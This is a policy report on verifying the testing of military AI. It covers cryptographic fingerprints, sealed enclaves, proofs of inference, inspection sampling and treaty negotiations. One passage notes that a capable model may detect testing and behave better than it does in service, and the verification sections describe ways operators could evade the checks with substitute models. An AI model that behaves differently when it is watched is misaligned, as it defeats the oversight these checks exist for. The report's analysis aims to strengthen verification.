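A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, commonly written as 64 characters. Changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint completely. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file, and it isn't feasible to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such fingerprints to link a test to the model that people later use. The steps below adapt that method to System K, adding the random number in the first step and the drone in the last.

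1. The army commits to a model. It joins the model file *M* to a long secret random number *r* and publishes the fingerprint *C* = H(*r*, *M*), where H is the hash function. Without *r*, anyone who owned the same commercial model could calculate its fingerprint and recognise it.
2. The testers commit to a test. They publish a fingerprint of the test program and the images, so that they cannot change the test later. The army does not see the images and cannot train its model on them.
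3. Someone starts a sealed environment, a protected area inside a computer chip that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The chip signs a statement of exactly which software is running there, using a secret key from its manufacturer. The army and the testers both check the signature.
4. Both sides send in their files in encrypted form. The sealed environment decrypts them, checks that the fingerprints match the published ones and runs the test. Neither side sees the other's files.
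5. The chip signs a short statement that model *C* achieved a certain result on this test. The statement goes into a public log from which nobody can delete an entry unnoticed.
6. Months later, a partner wants to check a drone in service. It sends the drone's computer a new random number. A security chip in the drone calculates the fingerprint of the loaded model and signs it together with the new number, which prevents the army from replaying an old answer. If the fingerprint is *C*, the drone carries the model that passed.

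The last step is the hardest to trust because the army owns the drone, which could contain one computer that answers questions and another that finds targets. The partner can reduce this risk by choosing the drone at random, showing its camera 50 images, and comparing its answers with model *C*'s answers to the same camera frames in the sealed environment. If a substitute model would answer differently on 5% of such images, the chance of at least one difference is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The army could still load another model after the partner leaves.

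A simpler method needs no special chips. The army gives its partners the fingerprint of each software version on the day it signs the test report. If a dispute arises later, an inspector takes a drone's storage unit, reads the file on a computer that both sides trust and compares its fingerprint with the one deposited. A ministry could start doing this now, and the deposit itself would reveal only how often it changes its software.

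### What the technical methods have achieved so far

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a language model of 8 billion parameters and ran 500 questions from each of three standard tests. Their sealed environment could use only ordinary processors, so the model produced fewer than 2 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Ordinary processors alone raised the cost about 22-fold, to $2.61, and the sealed environment roughly doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect that newer graphics chips with the same protection could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

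They also had to compress the model to make it fit, and it then scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% uncompressed. An army that compressed System K for a test would have to field the compressed version too, or the system tested would not be the one in use.

Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Allies may accept that, but China would be unlikely to rely on an American chip to test an American weapon. The chips' security record is also mixed. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 weaknesses found in Intel's and AMD's protective features in 2024.

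Cryptographic proofs avoid this dependence on a manufacturer. The model's owner turns the whole calculation into a set of equations and produces a file that others can check. If any step was false, the check fails with overwhelming probability. A "zero-knowledge" proof also keeps the model secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such a system, FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a particular reply came from it. Anthropic mentions that it could be used to check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

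Progress has been fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved 4,096 tokens from a model more than four times as large in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for 6.4 cents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve's overhead is still 70 to 95 times the normal computation. Some researchers are also working on proofs of how a model was trained, as in *zkLLMPoT* (2026).

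| Method | Largest model shown | Time or cost | Main gap for military use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed test (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Relies on the chip's manufacturer |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | 70–95 times the normal computation | By default, one proof covers a single token |
| Sable (Solberg) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Does not keep the model secret |
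| Proof of training (*zkLLMPoT*) | 13 billion | About 131 seconds for 512 tokens, after a commitment that takes 124–142 seconds per billion parameters | Tested on short samples of text |

Model size is probably not the main obstacle for a system like System K, since image-recognition models are usually far smaller than these. Solberg notes that earlier proof systems already covered convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images. But each new type of model needs its own engineering. An army would also want a zero-knowledge version, since Solberg estimates that Sable, as built, would leak a secret model after about 20,000 proofs.

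Song's more basic objection, in *FlashProve-Next* (2026), is that these proofs work with whole numbers, while normal AI software uses rounded decimals. The owner therefore proves something about a substitute and not the model it actually runs. In Solberg's main example, the whole-number version and the original model had the same first choice for the next token in 86.3% of cases. Song instead proposes proving random samples of the real calculation within a tolerance, but with the default settings, an operator could skip almost half of the counted computation and still pass.

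An army can solve this problem more easily than a company with a billion users can. It can test and field the whole-number version of its model, so that the proof describes the model on the drone. The army would have to accept any loss of accuracy, which it could measure in the same tests.

A drone only has to store its images and answers in flight, and the army can produce a proof afterwards for the few cases that matter. After the near miss with the civilian bus, the army could prove that version 2.3 had raised the alert. Schnabl and colleagues suggest a similar use for self-driving cars after an accident. Such a proof would show that the model gives this answer to this image, but not that the camera took that image. Proofs also can't make up for a badly designed test.

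### How many systems to check

Partners will rarely have time to check everything. Suppose an army declares 40 systems and has never properly tested four of them. The partners choose five at random. The chance that all five come from the 36 tested systems is

36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 ≈ 0.57.

They therefore have about a 43% chance of finding at least one untested system. The table shows how this chance depends on the number of checks and the number of untested systems.

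| Systems checked, out of 40 | 1 untested | 4 untested | 8 untested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 12.5% | 43% | 69% |
| 10 | 25% | 70% | 92% |
| 15 | 37.5% | 86% | 99% |

Three visits a year, the Vienna Document's limit on inspections, would be enough for fifteen checks if each team looked at five systems and told the next team which ones, to avoid repeats. Random checks are good at exposing widespread neglect but poor at finding a single bad case, so an army that skips tests on one especially sensitive system will probably go undetected for years.

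The figures also hold only if a check always exposes an untested system. If the auditors recognise a false test record only half the time, the 43% falls to about 23%. Thorough audits of five systems can therefore be more useful than quick audits of ten.

A 43% chance may still be enough to change behaviour, because it is above the threshold of about 33% in the earlier example of a state that gains a little by skipping tests.

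If the army leaves the four untested systems off its list, the partners won't find them even by checking all 36 that remain. Undeclared systems come to light only through other sources, such as battlefield wreckage, a manufacturer's brochure, an intelligence service or a staff member who speaks up. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence the methods closest to being ready, because they need little new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, and a small software project may involve only a dozen people.

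The endorsing states can make omissions riskier by agreeing that the list must include every system in a defined category. A partner that finds an unlisted system in that category has then found a false report, regardless of the system's quality. Without such a rule, the army that omitted it can say it did not think the system counted.

### Software updates and behaviour under test

Fingerprints can show that an army has updated its software since the test, but not whether the change was important. Correcting a typo in a menu changes the fingerprint as much as retraining the model does. The army could log each version's fingerprint with the reason for the change, and fingerprint the model and the menu as separate files. A changed menu might then need no new test, while a changed model would need at least a short one.

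Models that change during a mission, as in the first AUKUS trial, are harder to check because their fingerprint may change hourly. An army could freeze such a model before combat use and test the frozen version. If the model needs to keep changing during the mission, the army could at least keep a copy of every version so that investigators can later find out which one was running. Methods like those in zkLLMPoT might one day let the army prove that it trained the model in the agreed way, but nobody seems to have shown this for a drone.

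A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does in service. Testers can make this less likely by using material that looks like ordinary missions, and they can compare the test results with logs from the field.

### What computing power can and cannot show

Some researchers want to monitor computing power instead of software. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and the buildings that house the chips are hard to hide. The draft agreement on superintelligence assumes that intelligence agencies already know where most large data centres are. Help Net Security suggests that a scheme limited to military AI could track how much computing power each state uses, much as inspectors track nuclear material.

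A power meter can show that a data centre is busy, but the same chips can train a targeting model or serve a hospital's chatbot. There are several replies to this objection:

- Companies could log every job their chips run, and auditors could check the logs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think that basic logging would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%.
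- Inspectors could repeat random pieces of the declared work on trusted computers and see whether they get the same result. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes this as a way to check that chips only run permitted models and train no new ones. She cautions against staking everything on that approach.
- Devices on the cables between chips could record samples of the data passing through, and sensors could compare the chips' power use with what the declared work should need. Baker and colleagues believe that states could eventually make such methods reliable, but that cheats could get around them until research has advanced considerably.

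None of this equipment is ready for use between states. David (in Somerville) (2026), who does not claim to be an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

Even perfect monitoring of large data centres would miss most military AI. Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale computing from their scope and acknowledge that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of 6% is 6,000 chips, far more than an army would need to train a system like System K. Monitoring could help with planning tools built on the largest language models, but for a system the size of System K, partners have to rely on audits, visits and fingerprints.

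## What exchanges can do for norms and compliance

Audits and fingerprints can show that a ministry told the truth about a test, but they cannot make it test more. An exchange also cannot give a government orders, so any effect it has must come through people who already have some power over military AI, such as ministers, procurement officers, commanders and members of parliament.

### Five routes from information to conduct

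The table lists the ways shared information could change what armies do, and the evidence an observer would need to conclude that it had. The entries are inferences from how exchanges work.

| Route | How it could change conduct | Evidence that it works | What is easily mistaken for success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common standards | Ministries copy the shared form and glossary into their contracts and test rules | New contracts require the agreed fields; laboratories get closer scores on the same neutral system | Speeches that mention the standard |
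| Learning | Testers adopt a partner's method or act on its warning | A dated change to a test plan that cites the partner's finding | Well-attended workshops |
| Stronger safety offices at home | Officials use partners' questions to win staff, money or time | The office grows, or delays a system that is not ready | A new job title without staff |
| Reputation | Ministers fear looking careless to partners, parliament or the press | Criticised states change sooner than similar states that nobody criticised | Fewer reports of bad news |
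| Conditions on exports and joint operations | A buyer, seller or coalition commander refuses a system that has no test record | A lost sale, or a drone kept out of an exercise until its owner retests it | A rule with a waiver for every important partner |

The third route is easy to overlook because it works inside a single ministry. Suppose a test officer wants three more months for a winter trial of System K, but the artillery wants the software now. If two allies will ask for winter results before the next exercise, the officer can warn the minister that the artillery may miss the exercise without them.

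Conditions on sharing have the most force, but only a government with something to withhold can set them. Britain's August 2026 partnership with Ukraine lets it train its systems on battlefield data at the Avengers AI Labs. In September, Britain announced another partnership with the United States. Either partnership could require a test record for every shared model. But Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, stress how much Britain relies on American technology, so it could hardly threaten to refuse American systems.

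Even good evidence that members have changed may not show that the exchange caused the change. Suppose 20 members of an exchange raise the share of their AI systems with an up-to-date test from 50% to 80% in three years. If 20 similar states outside the exchange went from 45% to 65% over the same period, the comparison suggests that the exchange caused about 10 of the 30 percentage points. Even that is probably too high, because governments that care about testing are more likely to join. Non-members also have no reason to supply the figures. Organisers could reduce both problems by admitting states in two groups a year apart, preferably chosen by lot, and asking both groups for figures from the start.

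### Do states fail to keep promises, or only make easy ones?

*On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that governments usually mean to keep the treaties they sign, because they negotiated the terms to suit their interests and because following an existing rule is easier than weighing the pros and cons each time. When states fall short, the usual reasons are unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change a country's practice. The paper therefore recommends openness, technical help and discussion of disputed terms. It describes sanctions as costly, hard to organise and rarely useful for everyday compliance.

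Much about the AI declarations fits this account. The phrase "appropriate and rigorous" testing is unclear, and a state that imports its drones may lack both engineers and access to the software. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, which summarises five regional consultations held in 2025, describes differences in capacity as a lasting feature of the field. If Chayes and Chayes are right, a glossary and a few engineers on loan could do a good deal to improve compliance.

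George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accept that states keep most of their treaties, but suspect this is because the treaties require little. They measure an agreement's "depth" by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement usually gives states more to gain by cheating, so it needs a credible punishment.

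Keeping a promise is different from changing behaviour, as two hypothetical armies show. The first would have tested 90% of its systems anyway, promises 90% and delivers 90%. The second would have tested 40%, promises 80% and reaches 70%. The second army broke its promise, but it is the only one that changed, testing 30 percentage points more of its systems than it otherwise would have. Judging the armies by kept promises would wrongly rank the first above the second.

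The origins of the Political Declaration support the argument of Downs and his colleagues. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks, an Army legal adviser, published a commentary on each measure in November 2023. They trace the measure on unintended bias to an existing Pentagon principle and note that NATO's wording is very similar. Their example of senior oversight is a review that the Pentagon already required for most autonomous weapons. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) describes the first draft as essentially a restatement of American policy. The drafters removed its provisions on nuclear weapons before other countries signed up. The final text was therefore shallow for the United States and much of NATO. It could be deep for Libya or the Dominican Republic, which also endorsed the declaration, if their forces use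 military AI at all.

The two theories differ most clearly about what happens when a promise becomes burdensome. The American record fits poorly with Chayes and Chayes's account. No government has more testing expertise, and the United States chose the declaration's wording itself, so neither confusion nor lack of skill explains why it suspended work on the declaration. Their account is more convincing for states that endorsed the declaration but have never run a serious test. An exchange should probably offer those states help, but it would probably have little influence over a capable state that has changed its mind.

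### What the American trafficking reports achieved

The best evidence that monitoring can change policy with little threat of punishment comes from efforts against human trafficking. The US State Department has graded governments on these efforts in a yearly report since 2001, and Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons examined the report's effects in *Politics by Number* (2015).

Kelley and Simmons looked at whether and when each country made trafficking a crime. The early reports left out many countries, mostly because the department lacked evidence of a significant number of victims there. This let Kelley and Simmons compare countries in the report with those not yet in it. Their statistical models estimated how likely a country without such a law was to pass one in a given year, allowing for other influences on that decision.

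Countries included in the US Trafficking in Persons Report were more likely to criminalise trafficking, as were countries on its "watch list", a warning grade just above the lowest. Kelley and Simmons attribute this to social pressure from journalists, voters and other governments, who can use a simple grade to compare a country with its neighbours.

American law lets the government withhold some kinds of aid from countries with the lowest grade. Presidents have often waived this penalty, but some governments may still have feared for their aid as well as their reputation. The study also measured whether countries passed a law, which is much easier than convicting traffickers. The grades themselves can be changed under pressure. Reuters reported in 2015 that senior American diplomats had overruled the State Department's own trafficking experts on the grades of 14 countries.

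Part of the result probably carries over to military AI. Publishing a directive on AI or naming a responsible office resembles passing a law, since it is inexpensive, visible and either done or not. Public comparisons could well speed up such steps. The quality of a winter trial is not visible or easy to grade, so the study gives little reason to expect that comparisons would improve testing.

The State Department graded countries without their consent, which a voluntary exchange cannot do. A research institute could also work without consent by grading countries' published policies against the Political Declaration's ten measures. But its grades would not have the US government's influence or the risk of losing aid behind them.

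### What endorsing states have published since 2023

Several endorsing states have issued policies that match parts of the Political Declaration. These are among the clearest examples.

| State | Document | Bearing on the declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons (January 2023); guidebooks on testing AI and autonomous systems (2025) | The directive predates the declaration; the guidebooks give practical detail on testing |
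| Canada | Defence AI strategy (March 2024) | Sets out plans and principles for the whole defence department |
| United Kingdom | JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024) | Makes rules on safety, testing and responsibility binding within the ministry |
| Japan | Guidelines on AI in defence research and development (June 2025) | Sort equipment by risk and require legal and technical reviews |

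None of these documents is a report on how the state has carried out the declaration, and no endorsing state appears to have published one that covers the ten measures one by one. States that promised to "release appropriate information" have therefore published policies but little about their practice.

A policy can also change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. No new version was public by late September, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. An exchange could ask its members to announce such changes and explain which existing safeguards remain in force.

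States at the 2025 consultations reported wider progress, including new national strategies, defence frameworks and good practices in procurement and legal review. Afina credits regional dialogue between states with a "catalytic effect". This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the states described their own progress to the institute that ran the consultations. Armed forces that are buying AI also need a policy for it whether or not they take part in such dialogue.

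Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. Its policy on military AI, JSP 936, already includes a rule about testing, but outsiders cannot see how many systems have gone through it. Two years after the policy was issued, Cole and Wilkinson were still calling for mandatory testing and for openness about implementation. It would help if Britain reported each year how many AI systems are in service and how many have a complete test record for the current version.

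### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

On 28 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the staff of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation cut from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive). Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether it works in realistic conditions. The office oversees trials that the armed services run and reports on them to Congress.

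Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and he expected to save about $300 million a year. The service that wants a weapon now faces less scrutiny from people with no stake in it. If the office kept the same list of programmes, each remaining person would have about twice as many to watch. His defenders can point out that the services still run their own trials and that a second layer of review takes time.

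Partners could learn of the cut without an exchange, because Hegseth's memorandum was public. An exchange limited to policy documents would have misled them. The Pentagon published its detailed guidebook on testing AI in February, three months before the memorandum, so a partner who read only the guidebook would have concluded that American testing was getting stronger.

A better form would have included the number of people independent of the developers who review AI tests. The figures for 2024 and 2025 would have shown the drop, and a partner could then have asked which AI systems had lost their reviewer and who had taken over. No form could have shown whether the tests got worse. Any decline may take years to emerge, through failures in the field or weaknesses found in a later trial.

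The exchange could not have reversed the cut either, because the declaration sets no minimum staffing level and the United States could say that its testing remained "appropriate". An ally could still have changed its own behaviour, for instance by asking for the full counts from an American test before relying on the system.

### AI-supported targeting in the Iran war

American forces used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, according to the Washington Post investigation that InternetUA summarises. That rate, about one target every 86 seconds, does not show how carefully people checked the results. If 20 teams had divided the work evenly and worked around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target, while five teams would have had about seven.

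An American strike hit a school, and Cole and Wilkinson relay reports that an AI algorithm had identified the target from out-of-date data and that the people overseeing the process missed the error. A UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a potential war crime. The account of the AI's role rests on press reports, and the mistake may have been in a database that would have misled a human analyst just as easily.

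The table gives estimates of what a partner could have learned from an exchange that was already running before the war. The estimates are based on how sensitive each record is.

| What a partner might ask | Record with the answer | Would an exchange have supplied it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had anyone approved a chatbot for finding targets? | Statement of intended use | Perhaps, to close allies |
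| How often did it propose civilian buildings in tests, and how old were the data? | Evaluation result with its conditions | Only under a security agreement |
| How long did people spend on each target? | Mission logs | Almost certainly not |
| Why did nobody notice the school? | Investigation file | At best a summary, much later |

The second row is where an exchange might have helped. If a partner had asked how the system handles a building whose use has changed since the last update, it would have raised the problem behind the reported error. It is unclear whether the Pentagon would have acted on the question.

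The declaration also has a gap in senior oversight. Steene and Jenks explain that the oversight measure covers development and deployment but leaves use to the measures on law, care and training, which are the hardest for outsiders to check. Their commentary offers a useful standard for tests, which should be more rigorous the worse the consequences of a failure would be. By that standard, software that proposes targets in a city needs some of the most demanding tests an army runs.

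### Why governments defend or refuse voluntary rules

The officials who defended the Political Declaration could make a strong argument from its breadth. Steene and Jenks stress that it covers decision-support software, intelligence analysis and even payroll, as well as weapons. The declaration covers the chatbot in the Iran war, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons probably would not if a person approved every strike. They also called the text only "a first step", to be followed by meetings where states would help each other improve. Governments could start at once, without years of ratification. The weakness is that the next steps depended on continued American interest.

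The United States later raised a different worry. Explaining its vote against the 2025 UN resolution, it warned of "centralized control over a critical technology", as Klare reports. The best version of this objection is that AI is also a civilian technology, so international rules made for armies could spread to hospitals and banks. Sceptics of arms control would add that democracies may keep complying after their rivals stop. But the resolution called only for national and international efforts and three days of talks. The objection is much stronger against a supervisory agency than against an exchange of test methods, which a few states can run without giving anyone control.

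After China declined to endorse the A Coruña text, the Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang argued that military secrecy makes such rules extremely hard to verify and enforce, so each government fears that its rivals will ignore them while it complies. Jin added that AI changes faster than rules do, and that vague phrases such as "responsible use" could lock in the lead of countries that started early. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays Jin's article alongside the official Chinese statement.

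Jin's point about verification is largely right for software in the field, given the limits of fingerprints and inspections. It applies less to sharing test methods or contact points, where a state loses little if others don't reciprocate. The official statement, by Li Chijiang of China's foreign ministry, is also milder than Jin's article. Li said that China would keep its policy transparent and wanted weapons to remain under human control. Foreign officials could cite his statement on transparency and ask for the relevant policy documents.

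Events since 2023 support the case for binding law. A government can abandon a voluntary promise after an election without telling anyone, as the American retreat shows. A treaty would bind the next government too, unless it formally withdrew. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people directly, and to limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks (ICRC 2026). That limit would exclude objects such as bridges, which may become military targets only because of how an army uses them.

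These proposals are clearer than anything in the declarations, so compliance with them would be easier to check. But the treaty campaigners want would still require an exchange of test records if it covered testing, and the states that own the weapons would have to agree to it.

### The text on autonomous weapons and the November conference

The main route to such a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its expert group in Geneva adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument. The text covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, where the engagement results in loss of life.

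This definition leaves room for argument, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) shows. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology. The final version refers more loosely to components "operating together". Suppose System K sends a vehicle's position to an attack drone, and the drone strikes without anyone's approval. System K could then count as part of an autonomous weapon, and its owner might have to review its legality as an autonomous weapon. The word "capable" widens the definition further, since it might cover the combination even if the army always keeps an analyst in the loop.

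On the last day, American and Russian diplomats, each side with around ten lawyers, spent about 15 hours changing the text behind closed doors, and smaller delegations could not keep up (InternetUA). The final text lost safeguards that required systems to work "predictably" and "reliably", users to consider ethics, and a person to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The Red Cross had urged states in August to keep the elements in the draft, and ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft's "carefully crafted" wording.

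Reactions differed even among critics. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes campaigners who accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the text did not fully reflect the progress made, but judged it good enough to start negotiating a law.

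The convention's review conference in November had to decide on that step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 supporters, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same states as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

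*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty. A "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on the last day, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

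The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Any single state can still block the result. The Swiss president of the conference called this plan a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also welcomed it but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News.

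For an official building an exchange, losing the words "reliability" and "predictability" matters more than the legal form, because those are the properties that tests measure. States that wanted those safeguards can still apply them to their own systems, share how they test for them, and bring that experience to the talks. They can also share it in Geneva, at the separate dialogues on military AI that the UN General Assembly's First Committee decided in October to hold in 2027 and 2028.

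### When an exchange gives cover to poor practice

A ministry could cite its membership in an exchange when answering a critical question in parliament, and a manufacturer could cite the same membership in a sales brochure. Both would be using it as a mark of quality, although joining may have required only filling in a form.

Research on human rights treaties gives this worry some support. Oona Hathaway (2002) found that countries that had ratified such treaties did not consistently behave better than countries that had not, and some seemed to behave worse than expected. She suggested that signing can relieve the pressure for real change. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons later found that treaties improved conduct in some countries, mainly where people had the motive and the means to use them in domestic politics and courts. Few people are in that position with military AI,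 because test records are secret and the victims of a failure are often foreigners.

The organisers of an exchange could reduce the risk with a few rules:

- Members may not cite participation as proof that a system is safe, and suppliers may not advertise it.
- The secretariat publishes which questions each state left unanswered, even if the answers themselves are confidential.
- A state that misses two yearly returns loses its place on the public list of participants until it files again.
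- Each return includes at least one test that failed, or one system the ministry delayed, and says what happened next.

The last rule would be the hardest to agree on, and a dishonest ministry could pick a trivial failure. But the rule would at least make an unbroken record of success look odd.

An exchange among members also cannot cover the conduct of states that stay outside it. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians, the first documented case of its kind in Ukraine. Russia has endorsed neither the Political Declaration nor the A Coruña text, so an exchange among endorsers would have given its members no advance information about that drone. Organisers who promise the public that an exchange will make war safer should remember that it may include few of the relevant armies.

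### Influence from industry

Companies design most of the AI that armies use, hold much of the test data and often maintain the systems in service. According to Afina, participants in the 2025 consultations came to see structured contact with these companies as necessary.

The same dependence gives suppliers influence. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) warns that advice from companies can become undue influence over policies, norms and standards. States insist that decisions remain their "sole prerogative", but a government that cannot judge technical advice may follow it without noticing whose interests it serves. Officials need to know enough to set the terms on which companies take part.

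In a test exchange, capture by a supplier could look harmless. Suppose a supplier's software finds only 71% of vehicles under trees, and its engineer proposes that the common form report only average accuracy because "worst results" are hard to define. The argument is partly true, and the change would save everyone work, but it would also hide the weak result under trees. A ministry without its own engineers might well agree to the change.

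Funding is another channel of influence. Microsoft and seven governments fund the UNIDIR programme that ran the consultations. Afina discloses this at the start, and nothing suggests that the company shaped the findings. But an institute that hosts a repository of test methods should consider who funds it.

Participants in the consultations wanted neutral and independent channels between states and companies. An exchange could provide such a channel by letting suppliers comment in writing on a draft form, publishing their comments and leaving the decision to government testers. Experts should declare their current and recent employers. No supplier should choose the pass mark or the images for a test of its own product.

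Small states will struggle to apply these safeguards because they have the fewest engineers and often deal with the most powerful suppliers. Several of them could share an independent expert, paid from a common fund, who reads every technical proposal before they vote on it.
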